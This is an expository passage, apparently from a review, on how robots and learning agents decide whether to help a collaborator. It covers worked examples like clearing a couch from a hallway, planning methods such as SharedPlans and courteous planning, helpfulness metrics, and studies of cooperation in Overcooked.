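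A partner model that keeps the probabilities did better in a simpler setting. In *Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a drone shared three tasks with a vehicle that a person steered. Two tasks needed only the drone or the vehicle, and the third needed both. The drone estimated the person's target from distance and direction of travel, and changed its own target only if its confidence was at least 50%. If the person seemed to be heading for the joint task, the drone went there too. Otherwise, it took a different task from the person's. The pair finished 25.4% sooner than with a drone that went to the nearest unfinished task. But choosing among three places is much easier than predicting one of 14 kinds of household action and the objects involved.

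### The robot that finished first

In most of Szlatincsán and colleagues' runs, the robot finished its part while the simulated human still had work to do. As in CHAIC, the helper's share of the work doesn't show this, because the robot completed slightly more than half of the subtasks in every run.

Leaving the human to finish alone could be neglect by the robot, or it could result from what each agent can do. Only the human could clean, fill, pour, and switch things on or off. These steps tend to come last, since someone has to carry a dish to the sink before anyone can wash it. Once the robot has carried everything, there may be nothing left it can do.

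The human's exclusive abilities don't explain most of the gap, at least for the two Llama models. Szlatincsán and colleagues measured the gap as the share of the human's planning done after the robot had finished, minus the share of the robot's planning done after the human had finished. With complete knowledge of the objects, the gap fell from 8.1 to 3.9 percentage points for Llama 70B and from 14.5 points to slightly below zero for Llama 8B. The abilities were the same in both conditions, so much of the gap came from time spent searching. The prompts also presented the human as giving the task and the robot as receiving it, which may have affected their behavior. Since the "human" was a language model, a real person might have divided the work differently.

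Whether a robot finishes before its partner is a poor test of whether it neglected the partner. Suppose a robot has to carry two dishes and two books, at two minutes each, and only its partner can wash the dishes, at five minutes each. If the robot brings the dishes first, the partner can start washing after two minutes and finishes after 12. If it brings the books first, the partner can't start until minute six and finishes after 16. In both cases the robot completes four deliveries in eight minutes and the partner then works on alone, so neither the number of subtasks nor the robot's finishing time would show that bringing the books first neglects the partner.

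### Asking instead of guessing

A helper that can talk can also ask its partner what they need. In the couch example, as soon as the man enters the hallway, the robot could ask whether he needs to get through. At that point there is a 40% chance that he is stuck, in which case moving the couch would gain two minutes, so a reliable answer is worth 0.8 minutes, or 48 seconds. Watching him is worth only 34 seconds because it leaves some doubt.

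A question also doesn't have to interrupt the robot's own work. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse agents that each lack one piece of information and share one busy person who could supply it. In each period, an agent can either search for the information or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question to the person and carry on while it waits for an answer.

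Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds an existing answer half the time, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. Wang and colleagues weigh these chances against the interruption to the person, the time the person would spend answering, and the delay.

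They find that an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking earlier, even though it has less immediate need of the answer. This is because searching takes time away from that work, while waiting for a reply does not. The more boxes the robot in the house still has to carry, the stronger the case for calling out a question instead of standing and watching.

In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for how the agents' questions delayed each other cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes the person always answers correctly and the agents have good estimates of all the probabilities, which a robot in a new household would lack.

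Fang and colleagues varied how many questions a drone asked its operator in a search-and-rescue task. The operator gave an instruction such as to get the medicine from the box and take it to an injured person, without saying which of several boxes. The drone was also unsure which obstacles it could pass. One version asked nothing, and another asked about every uncertainty. A selective version first settled the target, then worked out which route it would take for each possible set of answers about the obstacles. It asked only what it needed to settle the route, keeping the expected burden of asking as low as possible, and never asked about an obstacle that lay on none of the candidate routes.

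| Version | Success in simple simulations | Success in complex simulations | Success with a real drone | Questions with a real drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 71% | 40% | 33% | 0 |
| Selective questions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.3 |
| Exhaustive questions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.7 |

The real-drone test used only three instructions, and two of them didn't specify the box. The version that asked no questions always went to the nearest box, which was the wrong one, so its low score mostly reflects the choice of instructions. The comparison between the other two versions is more informative. The selective version asked about half as many questions as the other and succeeded just as often.

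These questions were about the drone's own plan, and the operator was not doing part of the work. Asking a partner who is busy with the same task may be more disruptive, and the answers may help less. *PACT* (2026) tested robots that could ask people about their intentions over several days, and found that frequent asking did not reliably improve the help that followed.

A robot can also learn from a person's replies how willing they are to help. The robot in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) asks its partner to take on some of the steps and uses the replies to estimate how likely the partner is to agree next time. In one session, the estimate fell to 5% after the partner refused twice in a row. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the partner accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. The robot uses this estimate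 to decide which steps to do itself, so it doesn't keep asking someone who is unwilling to help.

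## Weighing help against the helper's own next step

Once the robot is fairly sure that the man in the wheelchair is stuck behind the couch, it still has to decide whether moving the couch is worth its time. That depends on how long the couch takes to move, how fast each of them delivers boxes and how much time is left.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot delivers a box every 200 frames. The man delivers one every 300 frames if the hallway is clear and none if the couch blocks it. Moving the couch would take the robot 600 of the 3,000 frames that remain, and the house holds more boxes than the two could deliver in that time. If the robot leaves the couch alone, it delivers 15 boxes and the man delivers none. If it moves the couch first, it delivers 12 boxes in the remaining 2,400 frames and the man delivers 8, for a total of 20, a third more than if it had left the couch alone.

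The robot loses three boxes by moving the couch, no matter when it does so, but the man loses a box for every 300 frames he waits. So the robot should move the couch immediately or not at all, unless it expects to learn something about the man in the meantime.

In general, clearing the path is worth it when

p × r_partner × (T − c) > r_helper × c

Here p is the probability that the partner is blocked, as estimated by the helper's partner model. The two values of r are the rates at which the two agents deliver items, per frame. T is the time left, and c is the time it takes to clear the path. The left side is the partner's expected gain, and the right side is what the helper gives up by clearing the path. The rule assumes that the partner starts using the path as soon as it's clear, and that clearing it achieves nothing if the partner wasn't blocked.

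With the numbers above, moving the couch gains the man eight boxes if he is stuck, and the robot gives up three either way, so the robot should move it if p is above 3/8. If the robot is certain that he is stuck, moving the couch is worthwhile as long as more than 1,500 frames remain.

The robot needs only rough estimates. If the man is certainly stuck and 3,000 frames remain, moving the couch would be worthwhile even if it took almost 1,200 frames, twice as long as expected, or if the man were instead nearly four times slower than the robot.

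### Planning too short a way ahead

A robot can apply this rule correctly at every step and still never move the couch. Suppose it counts only the boxes that will arrive in the next 1,000 frames. If it keeps carrying, it will deliver five. If it moves the couch, it will deliver two and the man one, with another on the way. So it fetches a box, looks 1,000 frames ahead again and reaches the same conclusion. The same happens to any planner that looks 1,500 frames ahead or less. Once only 1,500 frames remain, leaving the couch alone is the best choice, so someone who watched only the second half of the episode would find nothing wrong with the robot's decisions.

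A limited supply of boxes also weakens the case for helping. With ten boxes, the robot takes 2,000 frames to deliver them alone. If it moves the couch first, the two of them finish after 1,800 frames, which saves only 200. With seven boxes, moving the couch would make them slower.

The robot also needs to be surer that the man is stuck. If he isn't, the two of them can deliver ten boxes in 1,200 frames, or 1,600 if the robot moves the couch. Moving it risks losing 400 frames to save 200, so the robot should do it only if p is above two thirds.

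CHAIC's obstacle task also had about ten objects and 3,000 frames, but even the oracle's team delivered only 60% of the objects on average. Time usually ran out while objects were still undelivered, so the version with plenty of boxes is probably the better guide to that task.

### When the partner would manage anyway

Stone and Kraus (2010), in *To Teach or not to Teach?*, analyse a similar choice between two imaginary robots that collect cans from beaches. The robots take turns and can't talk, but each sees where the other goes and how many cans it brings back. The older robot always goes to whichever of two beaches has had the better average so far. The newer one knows the true averages and can also reach a third beach, better than both. It can make direct progress by going to the third beach, or it can go to the better of the older robot's two beaches and bring back fewer cans, so that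 the older robot sees how many cans it has been missing there.

In one of their examples, the third beach yields 10 cans on average and the other two yield 9 and 5. The older robot has seen one result from each of its two beaches, 6 from the better one and 7 from the worse one, so it is about to choose the worse one. Each robot has one trip left. If the newer robot goes to the third beach, together they can expect 10 + 5 = 15 cans. If it goes to the beach that yields 9, the older robot will more likely than not follow it there, and together they can expect more than 16. On average, the newer robot gives up one can for a better than even chance that the older robot gains four.

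With one trip left, the rule for helping has the same form as the rule for the couch. The expected loss from helping must be lower than the chance that the help works multiplied by the gain if it does. Stone and Kraus also prove that the newer robot should never demonstrate what the older one is about to do anyway. In one case with 15 trips left for each robot, they computed the best choice in 81,600 possible situations, and helping was best in only 1,300 of them. Some situations are much more likely than others, so these counts don't show how often a robot should help in practice, but they do suggest that helping is worthwhile only in fairly specific circumstances.

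More time usually makes help more valuable, because the partner has longer to benefit from it, but Stone and Kraus found exceptions. Suppose the three beaches yield 2.025, 2 and 1 on average, and the older robot has been lucky at the worst one. With one trip left, the newer robot should help, because it gives up only 0.025 for a 3.6% chance of gaining 1. With two trips left, it shouldn't, because the older robot will go to the worst beach, get a poor result and correct its own mistake.

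The man in the wheelchair might also get out by himself. If he would find another way round after 1,200 frames, moving the couch frees him only 600 frames sooner. He gains two boxes, fewer than the three the robot gives up. The T in the rule should therefore be the time he would otherwise stay stuck, which may be much shorter than the time left in the task.

### Intending that a partner succeed

These calculations assume the helper has already thought of helping. A robot that intends only to deliver boxes might never consider the couch. SharedPlans, a formal theory of joint plans and commitments, gives it a reason to. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) distinguishes an agent's intention to do something from its intention that something be the case.

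In the main example, Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. Kate intends to make the appetizer, which commits her to working out how and then doing it. She also intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. This second intention affects what she does, although she doesn't have to plan the steps for him and can't intend to make the lasagna herself, because that is Dan's job.

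Intending that a partner succeed rules out conflicting choices. If they have only one lasagna pan, Kate can't use it for spinach squares, so she has to choose a different appetizer. The intention can also lead her to help. If Dan's egg whites won't whip for the dessert, she might discuss the problem with him, and she should leave the mixer free when he needs it. In the house with the couch, a robot that intends for the man to be able to deliver boxes has a reason to think about what is in his way, even though moving furniture isn't part of its job.

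Kate may not know enough about Dan's plan to avoid every conflict. If his lasagna needs mushrooms and she doesn't know that, she might use them all for mushroom puffs. According to Grosz and Kraus, to be sure of avoiding such conflicts, she would have to consider every way he might cook, or the two of them would have to keep telling each other their full plans, and neither is practical.

The theory also handles uncertainty poorly, because an agent can intend to do something only if it believes it can succeed. Grosz and Kraus call this requirement too strong and say probabilities would work better, but they hadn't found a suitable way to include them. Without probabilities, the robot has a reason to move the couch but can't tell whether a 40% chance that the man is stuck is enough to justify moving it.

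### Recipe trees and the price of help

*Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009) added probabilities and costs to SharedPlans. Its example is another dinner, in which Bob makes the appetizer and Alice makes the main course. Neither knows exactly what the other is cooking, so each keeps a probabilistic recipe tree, a diagram of what the other might do and how likely each possibility is.

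The tree has two kinds of branching. The agents have to complete every branch under an "and" node, such as the appetizer and the main course of a dinner. Under an "or" node, they will choose one branch, and each has a probability. For example, the appetizer is mushroom puffs with probability 0.7, and otherwise one of two salads. The tree covers nine possible dinners. Mushroom puffs followed by chicken in tomato sauce has a probability of 0.35, which implies that the chicken has a probability of 0.5.

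The tree is much smaller than a list of every possible plan. With three recipes for each action, two steps in each recipe and three levels of detail, the list would have on the order of 3⁸ = 6,561 plans, while the tree would have only about 6³ = 216 parts. An agent would take too long if it planned for every possible situation each time it considered helping.

To evaluate a plan, the agent works up from the bottom of the tree, where each basic step has a probability of success and a cost. At an "and" node, the agent multiplies the probabilities and adds the costs. At an "or" node, it averages the probabilities and the costs across branches, weighting each branch by how likely it is. The agent then works out the plan's expected value, counting the final result and any parts that are valuable by themselves, such as an appetizer without a main course, but not chopped onions for a dish that fails.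 Finally, it subtracts the expected cost.

To decide whether to help, the helper predicts the tree for the group's plan without its help, then adds the helpful act and evaluates the plan again. If the expected value after costs goes up, the helper forms an intention to do the act.

Suppose Bob notices that the kitchen has no tomatoes, and there is a 50% chance that Alice is making the tomato sauce. Her other main courses can't fail, Bob's appetizer succeeds 90% of the time, and a successful dinner is worth 100 points. Without tomatoes, dinner succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If Bob buys them, this rises to 0.9. The trip adds 45 points on average, so Bob should go if it loses fewer than 45 points in other ways.

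But he can't look after his appetizer while he's at the market. If leaving it cuts its chance of success to 60%, dinner also has a 60% chance of success, and the trip adds only 15 percentage points. Kamar and colleagues list lost opportunities among the drawbacks of helping, along with the effort of communicating and the need for others to adapt their plans. *Managing Helpful Behavior in Collaborative Activities of Heterogeneous Agent Groups*, the summary of a thesis on the same problem, adds interrupting someone to these drawbacks.

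Bob may also be able to help with less effort by telling Alice about the tomatoes. She can then switch to another main course, which gains the same 45 points without a trip to the market. Under a similar rule in the method, Bob predicts how Alice's choices would change if she knew, and tells her if the improvement outweighs the effort of telling her. Alice can use a similar rule to decide whether to ask Bob about the tomatoes, averaging over the answers he might give.

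### Testing the rule in Colored Trails

Kamar and colleagues tested these rules in Colored Trails, a board game for studying how agents make decisions. Two computer players move across a board of coloured squares towards goals, and each move uses up a chip of the same colour as the square. They can see the board and each other's positions, but not each other's chips. Some squares turn into traps, which only one player, the observer, can see. Completing the main task earns 100 points, and each smaller goal earns 10. Each player's score also depends on how many chips it has left and on the other player's score.

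The observer can give its partner a chip, which is an enabling action if the partner needs that colour to reach a goal. Kamar and colleagues compared an observer that followed their rule with one that gave away a random chip and one that never gave any. They varied the penalty for giving a chip and how much the observer knew about its partner's chips, and averaged the scores over 500 games.

The rule did significantly better than both alternatives when the observer knew which chips its partner had. When the observer was very unsure, the rule's scores differed significantly at only one cost, 30, from those of the observer that never helped. So even a good rule for weighing help achieved little without a good partner model. An observer that doesn't know which colour is missing will often give the wrong chip or none.

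In a second set of experiments, the players could communicate about the traps. Kamar and colleagues tested an observer that told its partner about traps when the rule recommended it, and a partner that asked about them when the rule recommended asking. Both approaches did at least as well as always telling and never communicating, at every cost and level of uncertainty. Telling worked best when the observer had a good idea of its partner's chips, because it could then predict when the information would matter. Asking worked well when traps changed often and the partner expected this. A partner with the wrong expectations would either keep asking needlessly or fail to ask when it needed to.

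In the chip experiment, an uncertain observer usually did about as well by never helping as by using Kamar and colleagues' method, so their conclusion that the method beat fixed rules in every case is too strong.

### Counting other robots' future tasks

A robot can also weigh its own work against tasks that other robots haven't received yet. The living-room robot that Talukder and colleagues simulated, for example, could leave the bowl from the TV stand on the sofa or on the dining table. Here is how their three planners would compare the options, with invented costs in seconds:

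| | Bowl on the sofa | Bowl on the dining table |
|---|---|---|
| Current task | 20 | 26 |
| Living-room robot's next task | 60 | 58 |
| Kitchen robot's next task | 70 | 55 |
| Total for the myopic planner | 20 | 26 |
| Total for the selfish planner | 80 | 84 |
| Total for the courteous planner | 150 | 139 |

The myopic and selfish planners choose the sofa, and the courteous planner chooses the table. If V(s) is the cost of finishing the current task with the house in state s, and A_r(s) is the expected cost of robot r's next task from there, the three planners minimise:

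- **Myopic:** V(s)
- **Selfish:** V(s) + A_own(s)
- **Courteous:** V(s) + the sum of A_r(s) over every robot r, including the one that is acting

Nobody knows which task a robot will get next, so A_r(s) is the average cost of all its possible tasks, weighted by how likely each one is. To calculate it exactly, the planner would have to plan for every possible task of every robot, and repeat this for each state the house might be left in. Talukder and colleagues instead trained a separate neural network for each robot to estimate this average from a map of the objects and how they relate to each other. The network learns about the robot's limitations indirectly, because tasks cost more when an object is somewhere the robot can't reach or in a state it can't change.

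The planner then generates several ways of finishing the current task, for example by requiring that the bowl end up clean and in the sink. It chooses the one with the lowest total cost. If a new robot joins the team, only its own network needs training. Talukder and colleagues also tried a single network for the whole team, which had to be retrained for every combination of robots. It did slightly worse, taking 313 seconds per task with three robots in the restaurant, compared with 299 for separate networks.

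In the restaurant, courteous planning reduced task time by 20.5% compared with myopic planning, mostly because robots considered their own next task. The average task took 377 seconds with myopic planning, 321 with selfish planning and 299 with courteous planning, so selfish planning alone achieved almost three quarters of the saving. Considering the other robots added less. With only two robots, courteous planning took between 1.6% and 4.8% less time than selfish planning.

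The robot that cleans the restaurant also changes its behaviour depending on who else is there. When it clears a table alone, it leaves the dirty bowl on the nearest counter. If the cook is there, it washes the bowl and puts it in a cabinet near the stove. If the server is there instead, it leaves the clean bowl on a cart within the server's reach. With all three present, it leaves the clean bowl at the sink, which suits everyone reasonably well.

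### What courtesy saves and what it costs

A robot in the restaurant that can't finish a task alone can call on an idle robot for help. In the main experiments, each call added 100 seconds to represent the interruption. Talukder and colleagues varied this from 0 to 300 seconds and measured the average cost of a task, using shorter sequences:

| Cost of a call for help | Myopic | Selfish | Courteous |
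|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 272 s | 244 s | 246 s |
| 100 s | 336 s | 316 s | 283 s |
| 200 s | 408 s | 356 s | 337 s |
| 300 s | 453 s | 399 s | 352 s |

When calls for help added no time, courteous planning had no advantage over selfish planning. If the cook can get a clean bowl at any time by asking, the cleaner gains little by washing one early. When each call added 300 seconds, the average total was 12% lower with courteous planning than with selfish planning. The advantage was smaller at 200 seconds than at 100, but each average is uncertain by about 10 seconds.

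These costs leave out the time the robots spent planning. The myopic planner needed 0.1 seconds per task and the courteous one 17 to 31 seconds. When calls were free, courteous planning saved 26 seconds per task compared with myopic planning but took 31 seconds longer to plan, so a robot that had to stand still while planning would have lost time. At 100 seconds per call, it saved 53 seconds per task and took 30 seconds to plan. Calculating the future costs exactly, instead of using the networks' estimates, took 156 to 173 seconds per task and lowered costs by at most about 4%.

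The cleaner had no tasks of its own and could spend up to 100 seconds helping after every two tasks by the cook and the server. It tried random changes to an imagined restaurant and looked for the one it estimated would most reduce the time their future tasks took. The fall from 507 to 263 seconds per task may not include the cleaner's own work, but that work adds at most 50 seconds per task, so the saving is still large. Some of the saving probably comes from having a robot that can wash dishes at all, since neither the cook nor the server can.

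Courteous planning still looks only one task ahead for each robot. If a dirty bowl would get in the cook's way for the next five tasks, the planner counts only the first. A courteous robot may therefore do too little about lasting problems, much like the robot that looks only 1,000 frames ahead and never moves the couch.

### Measuring how much a helper helped

The methods so far help an agent decide whether to help. Researchers also need to measure how much an agent did help, and to compare this across tasks of different sizes. Freedman and Zilberstein (2017), in *Integration of Planning with Recognition for Responsive Interaction Using Classical Planners*, introduced the difference between the partner's cost alone and the team's cost. Saving four minutes means more in a five-minute task than in an afternoon's work, though. *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, which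 they wrote with Levine and Williams, therefore also uses a ratio that Levine had introduced in 2019:

relative helpfulness = (partner's cost alone − team's cost) / partner's cost alone

If a person needs nine steps to make a blueberry pie alone and six with a robot, the robot's relative helpfulness is 3/9, or 33%. A robot that does nothing useful scores 0, and one that already has a pie ready scores 1. A robot that keeps dropping the flour can have a negative score.

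Another version divides the saving by the largest possible saving. In one simulated run, the robot did nothing for the first two steps because it didn't know what the person was making. It then helped, and they finished the pie in six steps instead of ten. No team could have done it faster, so the robot scored 1 on this version, but 0.4 on relative helpfulness.

The paper also compared a tidy kitchen with a cluttered one, where cooks had to move some items to reach others. With the best possible plans, the robot's relative helpfulness was higher in the cluttered kitchen for five of six dishes and equal for the sixth. The clutter gave the robot more chances to help by moving items out of the way.

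Relative helpfulness is undefined in the couch case. The man can't deliver anything alone, so the time he would need alone is infinite, and the formula divides infinity by infinity. The plain difference doesn't distinguish the robot's options either. With ten boxes, the robot can finish in 2,000 frames by ignoring the man or in 1,800 by moving the couch, and the difference is infinite in both cases. A better baseline here would be the robot's time when it ignores him. By that measure, moving the couch saves 200 of 2,000 frames, or 10%.

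The result also depends on whose effort counts. If only the person's effort counts, the most helpful robot does all the work. *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* calls such a robot a lackey and suggests penalizing idleness, so that a team that shares the work scores best. Counting only the total time can also mislead, because a person who wants to do the cooking may not care that a robot could finish it sooner.

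A robot can also use the ratio while it works, by averaging it over the things its partner might be trying to do. In 2,100 simulated breakfasts, a robot had to help someone who was making oatmeal, cereal or waffles. It could act at once or wait to see what the person did. A robot that accepted more risk of failure helped more on average but was more likely to start on the wrong breakfast. The simulations stopped as soon as that happened and didn't count the time needed to undo the mistake, so they probably overstate the benefit of accepting more risk.

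### What the helper has to know

None of these methods works without information that a helper in an unfamiliar house might not have:

| Method | What the helper must know in advance |
|---|---|
| Rule for clearing a path | Both agents' speeds, the clearing time, the time left and the chance that the partner is blocked |
| Stone and Kraus | How good each option is on average and how much its results vary, how the partner chooses and how many turns remain |
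| Kamar and colleagues | The partner's possible plans with their probabilities, and the value, cost and chance of success of each step |
| Talukder and colleagues | Which tasks each robot might get and how likely they are, and what each robot can do |
| Relative helpfulness | The partner's goal and what it would cost the partner to reach it alone |

Kamar and colleagues also assume that the agents are truthful and agree on what the group is trying to maximise. Talukder and colleagues assume that tasks arrive one at a time and that the robots don't work simultaneously. Their robots therefore never face the hallway situation, where finishing a task means leaving a partner waiting.

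Small errors in this information can change the decision. In one of Stone and Kraus's examples, the newer robot shouldn't help if the older one has had one success in three tries at the better option, but should help if it has had two in six. But an error just large enough to change the decision usually does little harm, because the two choices are then worth about the same. Larger errors do more harm. If the robot in the first example estimates a 30% chance that the man is stuck when he certainly is, it doesn't move the couch, and the pair delivers 15 boxes instead of 20.

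## Training on a shared reward

Most trained helpers learn a policy by trial and error, usually from a shared reward, without ever doing calculations like these. Agents that train on a shared reward can learn to work side by side without helping each other, even when cooperating would score more. This happens although the shared reward seems to give them no reason to neglect a partner, since an agent that holds its partner back lowers its own score just as much.

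### How two learners settle for less

Suppose two robots have to bring boxes down from the upper floor of a house. Each can carry its own boxes the whole way, or they can cooperate by forming a relay, in which one leaves boxes at the top of the stairs and the other takes them down. If only one of them tries the relay, boxes pile up on the landing or a robot waits for boxes that never come. Both robots receive the same score:

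| | Partner works alone | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot works alone** | 10 | 4 |
| **Robot cooperates** | 4 | 12 |

If the partner cooperates with probability q, a robot that cooperates has an expected reward of 12q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 8q. A robot that works alone has an expected reward of 4q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 6q. Cooperating is better only if 14q > 6, so the partner has to cooperate more than 3/7 of the time, or about 43%.

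Now suppose both robots are still learning, and each cooperates a quarter of the time. Cooperating earns 6 on average and working alone earns 8.5, so both learn to cooperate less. As each robot cooperates less, cooperating earns the other even less on average, and eventually neither tries it. A robot that then starts a relay by itself gets 4 instead of 10. The robots have reached a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Cooperating is also an equilibrium and earns two points more, but both robots would have to change to reach it.

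This is the shadowed equilibrium problem. Fulda and Ventura (2007), in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, trace it to simple learners keeping one value for each of their own actions, even though the score depends on what both agents do. Such a learner averages successful and failed relays together, so the failures can hide how good a successful relay is.

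What the robots learn depends on the starting value of q. If each begins by choosing at random, q is 1/2. Cooperating then earns 8 and working alone earns 7, so they learn the relay. They settle on working alone only if q starts below 3/7. This could easily happen if cooperating takes several correct steps. For example, if the partner has to make two correct choices and an untrained partner gets each one right half the time, q is only 1/4.

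A third option can steer players away from the best pair of actions even when the partner chooses at random. *Independent RLs in cooperative MGs* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) discusses the climbing game, in which two players each pick one of three actions. The best pair of actions scores 11, but a player that picks its half of that pair loses 30 if its partner picks the second-best action. With a random partner, the best action averages −6.33, the second-best −5.67 and a safe action 1.67, although two players who both play safe score only 5. The paper also defines a shadowed equilibrium more strictly, requiring that an agent that leaves the better arrangement do worse than any agent that leaves the other one. The relay doesn't meet this definition, because leaving either arrangement gives 4.

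Two agents with the same reward can get stuck at an outcome that is worse than the best one by any amount. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves this with a game in which both agents score 0 if they both choose the first action, K if they both choose the second, and −P if they differ. Both choosing the first action is an equilibrium however large K is, because if either agent switches alone, both score −P.

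One remedy is to make the learners optimistic, so that each values an action by the best score it has ever had from it. The robots would value the relay at 12 and working alone at 10, and would choose the relay. According to Matignon and colleagues, this provably finds the best joint policy if the task involves no chance. If chance is involved, the learner can mistake a lucky result for a good action, so some methods learn from all results but faster from those that are better than expected. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two ordinary learners on a small grid tended to gather at a safe, lower-scoring location, and optimistic updates moved them towards the best one. But optimism is a way to train a team together, and an optimistic robot that later meets a partner who always works alone will score 4 every time.

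### Leaving the work to the partner

Designers often combine the shared reward with a private penalty for each agent's own effort, which can lead to one agent doing all the work while the other does nothing. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, give an example in which both agents receive 1 if at least one of them works, and an agent that works loses 0.4. If its partner works, an agent gets 1 by doing nothing and 0.6 by working. Once one agent is working and the other is idle, neither gains by changing.

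The same thing happened with pairs of agents trained in a simplified cooking game. The team earned 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot, and each agent lost 0.2 for every move and 2 for a collision. In all 30 runs with a standard training method, one agent avoided moving and benefited from the other's work.

Qu and colleagues address this by training each agent against an adversary that makes its partner behave worse, but keeps it close to its real behavior. An idle agent then loses a lot whenever its partner works less. In the example above, doing nothing is worthwhile only if the partner works more than 60% of the time. With enough of this training, both agents contributed and also did better with partners they hadn't trained with.

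This kind of caution would not help the two robots on the stairs. When a partner is unreliable, it makes sense to do some of the work yourself, but not to start a job that only the partner can finish. Under Qu and colleagues' formula, a more cautious robot needs its partner to cooperate more often before it joins the relay, with the threshold rising from 3/7 towards 1/2.

### Overcooked and training with varied partners

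Much of the evidence on shared rewards comes from Overcooked, a cooking game. Two players move around a small grid with onions, dishes, one or more pots and a serving point. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and deliver it. Each player and each free piece of counter can hold one item at a time. Both players receive the same reward for each delivery, usually 20 points.

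The simplest way to train an agent is with a copy of itself, but the pair may then learn habits that other agents don't share. Garrido-Merchán describes two agents that score 1 if they send the same symbol. One pair may learn always to send 0 and another always to send 1. Both pairs score perfectly, but an agent from the first pair scores 0 with an agent from the second. In a kitchen, the habit could be which way to walk around the counter.

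Developers therefore train agents with varied partners. They first create a population of partners, mostly by having agents play with copies of themselves, and then train a new agent with them. The goal is for the new agent to work with a stranger straight away, which researchers call zero-shot coordination. The methods differ mainly in where the variety comes from. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) includes partners from early in their training, when they were less skilled. Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) encourages partners to behave differently from each other, and Hidden-utility Self-Play (HSP) gives them hidden preferences like those a person might have. A fourth method, COLE, concentrates on pairings that work badly.

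Training with varied partners doesn't by itself solve the shadowed equilibrium problem. Suppose 30% of the partners in the population would join a relay and the rest always work alone. An agent that can't tell them apart averages 6.4 by cooperating and 8.2 by working alone, so it learns to work alone with everyone. If it could recognise each partner's type immediately, it would average 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 10 = 10.6. If the partners were also trained on the task reward, few of them may have learned to cooperate.

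### Counting cooperation in two kitchens

In a study published at AAAI in March 2026, Biswas and colleagues tested whether agents trained with these four methods cooperate or only score well. They based their measure of cooperation on constructive interdependence, so that it doesn't depend on the score.

In Overcooked, when one player puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the exchange counts only if the onion ends up in a soup, the first player never gets it back in the same state, and the second player has not held it in that state before.

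Biswas and colleagues also counted triggers, actions that the other player could build on, such as putting an onion on the counter. A trigger counts as unaccepted if the other player doesn't follow up. The definition is broad, since people sometimes put an onion down just to free their hands.

The study used two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the players, and one side has the onions and dishes while the other has the pots and the serving point, so neither player can make soup alone. In Counter Circuit, both players can reach everything by walking around a long central counter. Cooperation is optional there, but passing onions over the counter saves a walk.

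### Scripted and simulated partners

In the optional kitchen, the first partner was a simple script that kept putting onions on the counter. The agent only had to pick them up, cook them and serve the soup. Over 50 runs, the COLE agent accepted 11% of the script's triggers and the MEP agent 24%. The HSP and FCP agents accepted none and delivered no soup.

COLE's team averaged 0.60 constructive interdependencies, while full cooperation would have produced 4.43. MEP's team averaged either 0.83, according to Biswas and colleagues' table, or 1.83, according to their text, while full cooperation would have produced 6.59. Either way, MEP's team achieved less than a third of the possible cooperation.

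Each agent also played with a copy of itself. In the optional kitchen, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE had 10.2 constructive interdependencies and HSP only 1.8. HSP also had 12.3 non-constructive interdependencies, so the two copies did exchange items, but mostly to no purpose.

The third partner was a model that imitated human players. In the optional kitchen, HSP made more soup with this partner than COLE did (scores of 160 and 100), although HSP's team passed fewer useful items (4.5 constructive interdependencies, compared with 7.5). The MEP figures from this test need checking, because both of MEP's counts, 1.05 in the optional kitchen and 29.5 in the other, are identical to those it had with a copy of itself, although the scores differ.

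### Human partners

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students aged 18 to 31, five of them for a pilot, which left 31 for the main study. Almost two thirds had never played Overcooked. The table shows averages for each agent's games with people:

| | COLE | MEP | HSP | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation optional** | | | | |
| Score | 76.2 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 22.6 |
| Constructive interdependencies | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
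| Human triggers left unaccepted | 70% | 82% | 81% | 98% |
| **Cooperation required** | | | | |
| Score | 56.9 | 44.1 | 60.6 | 35.3 |
| Constructive interdependencies | 11.4 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 7.1 |
| Human triggers left unaccepted | 38% | 40% | 41% | 37% |

When cooperation was optional, the agents did not accept 70% to 98% of the interdependencies that people initiated, compared with 37% to 41% when it was required. An agent that can't get onions any other way has good reason to take them, so many of the interdependencies it didn't accept when cooperation was required probably involved spare onions or items that came too late. The difference between the two kitchens, which ranged from 32 percentage points for COLE to 62 for FCP, is therefore better evidence of neglect than the raw percentages.

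It also shows that the agents could take an item from a counter. All four did so regularly when they had no alternative, and mostly stopped when they could fetch the item themselves. Biswas and colleagues explain this by saying that the agents learned to work alone during training. The result fits that explanation, but they didn't test it directly, for example by checking how often the partners in training had offered anything.

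Across the human teams, the score correlated strongly with constructive interdependence when cooperation was required (0.81) and weakly when it was optional (0.19). The first correlation is partly arithmetic, because three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup in the divided kitchen, so counting constructive interdependencies there is nearly the same as counting soups. At 20 points per soup, COLE's human teams delivered an average of 2.8 soups with 11.4 constructive interdependencies, or about four per soup. The averages for the other three agents also come to almost exactly four.

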